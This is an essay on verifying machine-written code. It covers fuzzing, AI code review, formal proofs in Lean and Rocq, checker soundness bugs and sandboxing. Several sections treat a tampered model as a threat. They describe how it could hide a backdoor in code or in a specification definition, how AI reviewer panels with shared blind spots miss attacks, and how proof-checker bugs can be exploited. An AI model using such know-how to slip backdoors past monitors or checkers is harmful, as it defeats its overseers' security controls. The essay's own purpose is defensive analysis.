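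Fuzzers can also miss crashes that need an unusual input. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. FFmpeg divides a video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. In that table 65,535 means "no owner", but a frame could have a slice with that number. Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, so fuzzers never reached that number. The flaw went undetected for 16 years until Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong security skills, found it.

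### Bugs that break an unwritten rule

The excessive refund is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. In testing, an oracle is anything that can recognise a wrong result, and a crash is the most convenient one. The study compared four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs.

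The researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression tool zstd and one in Brotli, another compression tool. They gave the model, Claude Mythos 5, the unrepaired code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if any input made the unrepaired and repaired versions give different results. The researchers scored the inputs only afterwards.

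In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue step by step that the code obeys its rules, and a step that fails points to a bug. For the other two methods, the model worked with a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine. The researchers ran every method with the code alone, and again with a statement of the rule that the bug broke. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results:

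| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

With the rule, the model in the symbolic execution trial found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two.

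Giving the model the rule nearly doubled its code review score. So the model had missed about nine of these bugs only because it hadn't been told what the code was supposed to do. Anthropic's researchers say the remaining difficulty is "forming the hypothesis given only the source code."

The rule hardly helped the fuzzer, which still had to reach an input that violated the rule. This result makes fuzzing look worse than it is. Developers have fuzzed projects like SQLite for years, so the bugs that fuzzing finds easily were probably gone, and the researchers picked bugs of a kind that rarely causes a crash.

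Newer models did better at code review without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of this improvement. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five (56%). Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the other 12. The improvement is real, but 15 out of 21 probably overstates how well Mythos 5.2 finds unfamiliar bugs. Memory affects the comparison between methods less, because all four used the same model.

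Outside the benchmark, the same methods found new bugs in software that protects other software. Code review showed that Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware, could let unverified firmware run. Informal proofs revealed several dozen problems in the Rust compiler and more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel. In one case, the Rust compiler accepted a program that used memory after freeing it, which Rust is designed to prevent.

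Bugs that don't crash the program seem to be common. Palo Alto Networks ran an AI system called NOVA over 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), only 8% were the kinds of bugs that fuzzing is suited to finding. Many of the rest were failures to check whether a user was allowed to do something, like the missing check on the administration panel that DeepSeek-R1 built. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, has not named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count.

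### Where the rules come from

Programmers can help a fuzzer by writing the rule into the program. In the refund function, a programmer could add an assertion, a line that stops the program if the refund exceeds the payment. The logic bug then causes a crash, which the fuzzer can detect. Code-Augur adds such assertions to a project and steers the fuzzer toward inputs that come closer to breaking one. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading AI agents on two benchmarks. This is a far better result for fuzzing than Anthropic's, perhaps because the fuzzer received feedback on how close each input came to breaking an assertion.

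A model can often work out the rule a function should follow from its name, its comments and the way other code uses it. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that does this and then writes property-based tests. It found that a function in NumPy, a popular mathematics package, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has only positive ones, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. But only 56% of the 50 reports the researchers selected for checking described real bugs. When a model ranked all 984 reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

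One of the agent's mistakes shows why this is hard. It reported an apparent bug in a calendar package, which gave dates for Easter that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because those dates were in the older Julian calendar. Nobody could have determined from the code alone whether the behavior was intended.

Repairing code also requires knowing the rule. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University had AI agents try to fix 112 real security bugs, then ran the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the fixes. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%. Some patches rejected any unusual input. In the shop, a patch like that might stop a crash by refusing every refund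 on an order with a discount.

### Thousands of findings and few repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models so they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. By 22 May it had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures below come from Anthropic's public ledger (2026).

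| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The high confirmation rate may not apply to the unreviewed candidates. Echo, which sells supply-chain security, said of the May figures that the reviewed cases were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most severe, and those may also be the most convincing. "Confirmed" also includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

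The model's severity ratings have held up worse. The project had produced 88 security advisories by May, 27 of them with CVE numbers. Mythos Preview had rated eight of those flaws critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessment. The maintainers of Temporal Server, for example, rated one "critical" flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. In April, though, Carlini and colleagues had reported that outside contractors agreed exactly with 89% of 198 ratings. I can only guess at the reason for the gap, but maintainers know how people install and use their software, which the code alone doesn't reveal.

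VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a much less favorable conclusion from the November ledger. It counts only 217 repairs, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic's count of repairs is higher, at 629. VulnCheck counts only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's count is the better measure of repairs, and by that measure the repaired share of reported flaws has risen from 6% in May to 12%. But VulnCheck understates the problem of duplicates by dividing them by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 4.4%. Only 7,349 findings have an entry in the ledger, and duplicates make up more than a fifth of those.

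Anthropic's models are adding findings faster than people can review them. Between the two dates, the models added about 91 findings a day, while outside firms reviewed about 27. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the models added no more.

Since October, Anthropic has offered a free scanner that sends unreviewed reports straight to maintainers who ask for them. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known and one invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl, however, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

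One likely reason is that curl had few serious flaws left. Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* reports that other AI tools had already helped fix 200 to 300 bugs in it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, considers the Mythos publicity mostly marketing but rates AI analysers well above traditional ones. The same auditor has fewer real flaws to find in cleaner code but just as many chances to raise false alarms.

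### Why most alarms about malicious code would be false

Malicious changes are much rarer than ordinary bugs, so this effect is much stronger for them. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three AI reviewers did catch between 85% and 91% of the attacks that other AI agents had planted in open-source code.

Suppose a large firm merges 10,000 changes, of which 5 are malicious. Its AI reviewer flags 90% of malicious changes and, by mistake, 1% of harmless ones. The expected numbers are:

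- real alarms: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95
- share of alarms that are real: 4.5 ÷ 104.45 = 4.3%

Somebody who investigates 20 of these alarms has about a 40% chance of finding nothing malicious, and may well start to skim. Still, the automated reviewer has reduced 10,000 changes to about 104, which is few enough for a person to read. Some of the false alarms will also be unintentional mistakes worth fixing.

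The firm could send every flagged change to a second reviewer with the same error rates, and act only if both object. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, about one false alarm would remain and 80% of alarms would be real. However, 19% of malicious changes would get through, up from 10%.

False reports of memory errors are easier to filter out, because the auditor can run the suspected exploit and see whether the program crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that, for this reason, all 112 of an earlier model's bug reports to Firefox were genuine. A refund function that pays double doesn't crash, so the firm still needs a rule to check it against.

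A 10% miss rate is also more serious when an attacker can try repeatedly. The chance that a reviewer catches all of ten independent attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%.

This assumes that the attacker can keep trying after being caught. If the firm bans a contributor the first time it catches a malicious change, the attacker succeeds only if the reviewer misses the first attempt, and the chance falls back to 10%. The attacker could try again from new accounts, but earning trust takes time, and Jia Tan spent two years on xz. A tampered model is harder to deal with, because it keeps getting new attempts if the firm treats each alarm as an accidental error by its coding agent and only fixes the line.

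### When the checkers share blind spots

These calculations assume that the checks are independent. Engineers once made the same assumption about programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will hardly ever be wrong at once.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The programs were reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures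 were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students working separately made mistakes in the same places.

The same thing can make a panel of AI reviewers little better than a single one. Three independent reviewers that each miss 10% of flaws would together miss only 0.1%. Now suppose that 8% of flaws are invisible to every model on the panel, and that each model misses about 2% of the rest at random. Each reviewer still misses about 10%, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. But the three together miss 8%, and a hundred would do no better. An attacker who happens on one of those shared blind spots would get past the whole panel on the first attempt.

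Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or design shared more errors, but the errors of the most accurate models were closely correlated even across companies. Those were exam-style questions, not code reviews. In programming, the clearest sign of shared errors so far is the 104 non-existent packages that all five models in Churilov's study invented.

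The bugs that different models find overlap only partly. Cloudflare ran several models on its own code, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" as Mythos Preview. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) adds that each model finds a different share of the bugs, and it recommends using one model to find flaws and another to check them. It gives no figures for how much this helps.

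The overlap matters most when a model reviews code that it or another model from the same family wrote. A model that doesn't recognise a pattern as dangerous is more likely both to write it and to approve it. But agents recognise many of their own mistakes when asked to look, so some of the flaws they leave behind are not blind spots of this kind. A small test by a newsletter, Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, is consistent with this. Five models reviewing their own code caught 13% of certain failures that appear only under real-world conditions, but they caught all of these failures when asked what could break in production. Changing the question may therefore help more than having another copy of the model repeat the same review.

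Tools that work on other principles are less likely to miss the same bugs as a language model. A fuzzer tests code by running it, so its results don't depend on whether the code looks reasonable or what the comments say. Amazon says its new Project C2, which relies on mathematical logic, has found around 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, including some that language models miss (iTnews, *AWS unveils new software bug finder*). The approach is sound, but these results are Amazon's claims about its own product.

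A firm can measure how often its own checkers miss the same flaws. It could run two AI reviewers on 200 known flaws that the models are unlikely to remember. If each reviewer misses 20 and their misses are independent, both should miss about two of the same flaws. If they miss 15 of the same flaws, the second reviewer adds very little, and the firm would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check.

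## Can a machine-checked proof replace reading the code?

The backdoor in the shop's refund function refunds more than the customer paid for an order of two items at $349.05. Testing the function on 300 random orders will almost certainly miss this. Trying to prove that no refund exceeds what the customer paid will reveal it, because the proof has to cover every possible order. Proving that a program meets its specification is called formal verification, and a proof checker, such as the kernel of Lean or Rocq, checks whether the proof is valid.

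### Code that arrives with its proof

In 1997 George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, described how to accept software from a stranger on these terms. Necula called the method proof-carrying code, and it works like this:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only its own memory.
2. The author writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
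3. The recipient's software works out from the delivered code exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker goes through the proof, and the recipient runs the program only if every step is valid.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the author, which could be a tampered model, because the recipient's own software derives the statement to be proved from the delivered code. The author therefore can't send a harmful program with a valid proof about a different one. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the checker rejects the proof because it no longer fits, or the altered program also obeys the policy.

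The program's author does most of the work, because finding a proof can take years while checking one is routine, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker rejects any program that comes without a proof.

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann would choose machine-written code with such a proof over code written by a person.

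### Two specifications for a login

A proof is only as good as the statement it proves. Here is a login function in Lean with a backdoor:

```lean
def login (stored typed : String) : Bool :=
  typed == stored || typed == "blue-heron-4471"
```

`stored` is the user's real password, `typed` is what somebody has just entered, and `||` means "or". (A real system would store a hash of the password.) Suppose the specification is "the right password is accepted":

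```lean
theorem right_password_works (stored : String) :
    login stored stored = true := by simp [login]
```

The proof is the text after `by`, which instructs Lean to substitute the definition of `login` and simplify. Any text equals itself, so the first comparison is true, and "true or anything" is true. The theorem is correct and Lean accepts it, but anyone who knows the strange password can still get into every account.

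A better specification is "access is granted if and only if the password matches":

```lean
theorem only_right_password_works (stored typed : String) :
    login stored typed = true ↔ typed = stored
```

The same short proof works if the programmer deletes the backdoor, but no proof exists while the backdoor is there, because the statement is false. If the real password is "swordfish" and somebody types `blue-heron-4471`, the left side is true and the right side is false. Hiding the trigger behind a hash would not help the attacker, because the statement would still be false and the defender does not need to find the trigger. But a missing proof is not evidence of a backdoor, because a program without one can also be too hard to prove correct.

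Even the better specification covers only the function's answer. In Lean, a function like this one can only return an answer. In Python or C, it could return the right answer and also send the typed password to a stranger, so the specification would have to forbid that separately.

### From person-years to weeks

For a long time, hardly anybody could afford such proofs. The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, a firm whose agents write 250,000 lines a month would need about 575 person-years to verify each month's code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed less proof for its size. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's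 *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

AI systems now write many of the proofs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) verified cryptographic code already in production. Tools translated the code from Rust into Lean, existing libraries supplied the mathematical specifications, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, completed the proofs. Cryptography suits this approach because mathematicians have already defined what the code should compute. However, the translation tools are part of the trusted computing base, because an error in them could produce a valid proof about a slightly different program.

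Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest project so far, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem that took a few weeks. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The researchers got their specifications from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzzes open-source libraries by running small programs that pass them generated inputs. Each program has an unwritten rule that no input should make it crash. A fuzzer checks this rule on a sample of inputs, and Claude tried to prove it for all of them.

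EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these small programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and run in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux.

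The attempt to prove the rule also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine reports that one, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Another could make a program write outside its memory while decompressing a file. Claude fixed bugs it found and proved the fixed code correct, so some of the proofs don't apply to the versions people had already installed.

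These are strong results about a narrow property. A proof of the no-crash rule would not rule out most of the flaws that Palo Alto Networks' NOVA reported, such as missing permission checks. The shop's refund function could pass with its backdoor intact once somebody had fixed the division by zero. Also, most servers use processors other than RISC-V, for which a compiler produces a different binary. A mistake in the source code would usually affect both binaries, so the RISC-V proof is good evidence that the other binary follows the rule, but it doesn't prove it.

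### A kernel verified down to the bytes

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to help verify all of xv6, a small operating-system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of kernel code. The work took 102 days, including building the mathematical framework.

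Their main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If somebody types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted error messages. To prove this, they had to show that eight processor cores can share memory without corrupting it, that files survive a power cut at any moment, and that no other program can damage the kernel. The theorem also covers unverified programs. If the user runs one in the system's sandbox, it can print anything, but it can't harm the kernel, and the system behaves as specified after the next restart.

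Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved all this about the bytes of the finished binary, so the compiler and the other build tools are outside the trusted computing base. If the compiler had inserted something that broke the theorem, as in Thompson's attack, the resulting binary would have had no valid proof.

The proof also had to cover machine code that a human reader would find baffling. The C source divides a distance in memory by 360, but the binary contains no division by 360. Instead, it shifts the number by three binary places, which divides it by 8, and then divides by 45 by multiplying by a 19-digit number and keeping only the last 64 bits. The same trick is easier to follow with 8-bit numbers, where the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256. Since 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1, multiplying by 165 has the same effect as dividing by 45. For example, 90 × 165 = 14,850, which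 leaves a remainder of 2, and 90 ÷ 45 is 2. This works only for exact multiples of 45, and the proof had to establish that the compiler had used it correctly.

Along the way they found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. Students read this kernel to learn how operating systems work, so many people had presumably read the code that contained at least some of these bugs.

The agents wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them, so nobody had to inspect them. But the two researchers designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Even at this pace, verifying the 250,000 lines the firm produces in a month would take more than ten years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the framework now exists and most business software is simpler than a kernel. However, few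 firms employ people who could supervise such a project.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody has understood

Mathematicians have recently had to decide whether to trust a proof that runs to more than 17 million lines of Lean. Working with Claude, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found this proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and published it on 20 November 2026. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need over 20 years of full-time work to read it. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge acknowledges that the proof uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand.

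The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement and not an easier one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume its conclusion anywhere in its 17 million lines.

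Sutherland also ran separately written checkers. One of them, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly. It also quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human yet understands it.

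So people can have good reason to trust a proof they cannot follow at all, provided they understand the statement it proves. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because mathematicians had long agreed on the statement, and people with no stake in this proof had written the formal version. The online shop has no such definition of a correct order search, and its program also has to run on real machines.

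### Bugs outside the proof

The file compression program lean-zip shows what can go wrong when a proof covers only part of the software. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and made more than 105 million attempts. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

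One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the header of a ZIP archive, about which nobody had proved anything. The header of a 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size, and crashed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. A 64-bit number starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴, so if a file falsely gave *n* as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The program would then read the file into 23 bytes of memory and overwrite whatever came after them. Lean's developers fixed this on 14 April, according to the release notes in Lean (2026).

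The answer to both bugs is to prove more. Somebody could write a specification for the archive reader, and a proof about the finished binary, like the one for xv6, would also cover the runtime. The attack was also an impressive test of the part the agents did verify. kirancodes compares it with earlier tests of CompCert, which found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

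But the theorem about getting the original data back is weaker than it sounds. It would also be true of a program that simply returned the data uncompressed. And it covers only files that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. The agents proved other theorems about the compression format, but a buyer who read only this one could easily overestimate what it guarantees.

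Public announcements can make this worse. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced an effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

The program in the proof can also differ from the one that runs. FlashProve is a prototype that produces evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. Its developers proved the protocol secure in Lean, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. Somebody has to compare them by hand. The developers also wrote a verifier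 in Lean, which agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test but is too slow for everyday use.

### Properties that nobody proved

The xv6 theorem does not rule out information leaks. Suppose a program leaves a password in memory when it finishes, and the kernel gives that memory to another program without erasing it. Nothing has crashed and the kernel is undamaged, so a kernel with this flaw could in principle still satisfy the theorem.

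To exclude such leaks, researchers prove a property called non-interference: if two runs of the system differ only in one program's secret, the other programs observe the same thing in both. Researchers completed such a proof for seL4 in 2013, but it didn't cover leaks through timing.

Even the login function can leak a password through its timing. If the function compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with a correct first character than one with a wrong first character. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password character by character. The function still grants access if and only if the password matches, so the better login theorem remains true.

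Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did not prove that xv6 ever does anything. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy their theorem, because it would never print anything wrong. They point out that whether xv6 responds is easy to check by starting the system and typing a command, so an ordinary test is enough for an omission this obvious.

Other omissions are harder to notice. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. A partial answer is to specify exactly what a program may do, as the "if and only if" does for the login, instead of listing known dangers. An unforeseen attack will then violate the specification if it changes the program's answers, but not if it works through timing or another effect that the specification doesn't cover.

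### When the checker is wrong

Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that proof checkers made it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past". In July 2026 somebody did it.

According to the Collatz conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a Lean proof that the conjecture is false, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, somebody traced the result to a bug in the kernel (issue #14576). *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a separate demonstration that used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Since anything follows from a contradiction, an attacker could have used the bug to "prove" that the backdoored login was safe.

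It was Lean's second such bug in a week. A release on 22 July had fixed the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Exploiting either bug required a malicious metaprogram, a program inside the Lean files that runs while Lean is building the proof. Someone who builds a stranger's proof in the ordinary way is therefore running the stranger's code. The tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs, comparator, was immune to the first bug but not to the second.

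The usual protection against a faulty checker is to use several. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written Lean's kernel in different programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. In the July case, according to Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both.

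Independent checkers protect well against honest mistakes, because a mistaken proof would have to trigger a different bug in each checker by chance. But an attacker can study every checker the buyer might use and build one proof that defeats them all. Each additional checker adds work for the attacker, but AI can do some of it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reacted to the false disproof by warning that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", as quoted by Brossard.

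Lean's developers fixed the kernel the day they received the report and promised to invest in more independent checkers. Stronger defences existed by November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. (By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, such a proof must assume something beyond the logic it shows to be reliable.) The people checking the Riemann proof also worked from an inert export, a file containing the proof's steps but no programs that could run and interfere.

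Machine-checked proofs are also easier to recheck than human reviews are to redo. When somebody finds a bug in a checker, everyone can run their old proofs through the repaired version, often in minutes. A firm that discovers one of its reviewers was careless has to pay somebody to reread all the code that person reviewed.

### Who reads the specification?

If the checker is sound, people can skip the proof and read only the specification. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a digital-signature library built for this kind of reading. It explains that reviewers of one of the library's proofs can concentrate on a few hundred lines of Rocq, which define what an attacker may do, what counts as a forgery, which assumptions the proof makes, and what the theorem states. Rocq checks both of the library's proofs in about four minutes on a laptop. A separate command rejects unfinished proofs and any assumption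 not on an approved list.

A few hundred lines of Rocq are much harder to read than the same amount of Python, so the library comes with a tutorial for people who have never used Rocq. Suppose that the firm with 250,000 new lines a month needed one line of specification for every 50 lines of code, and that a trained reader could read 100 lines of specification an hour. The firm would spend 50 hours a month reading specifications, compared with 625 hours for the code. Both assumptions are guesses, and business software with many special cases could need far more specification per line of code.

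The firm will be tempted to let an agent write the specification as well. Suppose that the agent proves "access is granted if and only if the password is correct", and the specification includes this definition:

```lean
def isCorrect (stored typed : String) : Prop :=
  typed = stored ∨ typed = "blue-heron-4471"
```

(`∨` means "or".) The theorem now permits the backdoor, and the proof is valid. A manager who reads only the English summary would approve it. Reviewers therefore have to read every definition the theorem depends on, or compare the theorem with a statement somebody else wrote, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis. A definition is an obvious place for a tampered model to put a loophole, but an untampered model could also write a definition that is slightly too permissive by mistake.

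For some tasks, nobody has to write a specification from scratch. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating programs from Rocq into Lean. The tool reads the original program and automatically generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. Much new software is a variation on existing software, so other projects could use the same approach. But a program that provably behaves like an older one also has its flaws. If the shop had its order search translated into another language this way, the new version would still have the SQL injection vulnerability.

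The owner can test a specification much as a programmer tests code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich illustrate theirs with short keyboard sessions that it allows or forbids, which people who don't read Rocq can follow. The owner could also have someone break the program on purpose and see whether an agent can still prove the theorem. For example, if the refund backdoor were changed to pay back the full price instead of double, a customer who returned one of the two items would get all $349.05. The rule that no refund exceeds the payment would still hold, so the test would show that the rule is too weak.

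Two models from different companies could also write separate specifications from the same request, and a third could try to prove them equivalent. Models make some of the same mistakes, so agreement between the specifications is only weak evidence that they are right, but each disagreement gives the owner a specific question to answer. For example, if the shop wants a guarantee that no customer ever sees another customer's orders, one specification might let the recipient of a gift track the parcel and the other might not. Code could be proved to meet either specification, so somebody at the shop would still have to decide which one it wants.

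## How can the harm from unaudited code be limited?

A shop can limit what a program is able to do even if nobody there can read the program or write a specification for it. Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, giving each program only the permissions its job requires. To apply the rule, the shop only has to understand the program's job.

### One photo in, one photo out

Suppose the shop's customers can post photos with their reviews, and an agent has written a program that converts each upload into a smaller file. The converter has to read one file and write another, and it doesn't need the network. The shop can run it in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces:

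```
may read:   upload.png
may write:  review.jpg
network:    none
```

A program can't open a file or contact another computer on its own. It has to ask the operating system, which refuses any request outside the policy, whether the cause is a bug, a backdoor or an attacker who has taken over the converter. (A real policy would also let the converter read its own program files, and would cap its memory and running time.)

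| What the converter does | Result in the sandbox |
| --- | --- |
| Sends the shop's customer list to a stranger | Blocked, because it can neither read the list nor use the network |
| Encrypts the shop's files for ransom | Blocked, except for the one output file |
| Has a memory error that lets a malicious photo take control of it | The attacker controls the converter but can reach only the two files |
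| Hides private data from the photo in the output | Not blocked |
| Writes an output file that attacks the program that opens it | Not blocked |

Private data can leak through the output, because the shop publishes it. Photo files from phones often include the location where the photo was taken. A malicious converter could encode that location in tiny changes of colour, and anyone who knew the encoding could read it from the shop's website. If the converter kept running between uploads, it could also hide one customer's photo inside the next customer's. The shop can prevent this second leak by starting a fresh sandbox for every photo.

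The order search is harder to contain because it needs to read the orders table. But some databases can restrict access row by row, so that a connection opened for Alice can read only Alice's orders. Then neither the blue-heron backdoor nor the SQL injection would return anything Alice couldn't already see. This works only if the order search can't change which customer the connection belongs to.

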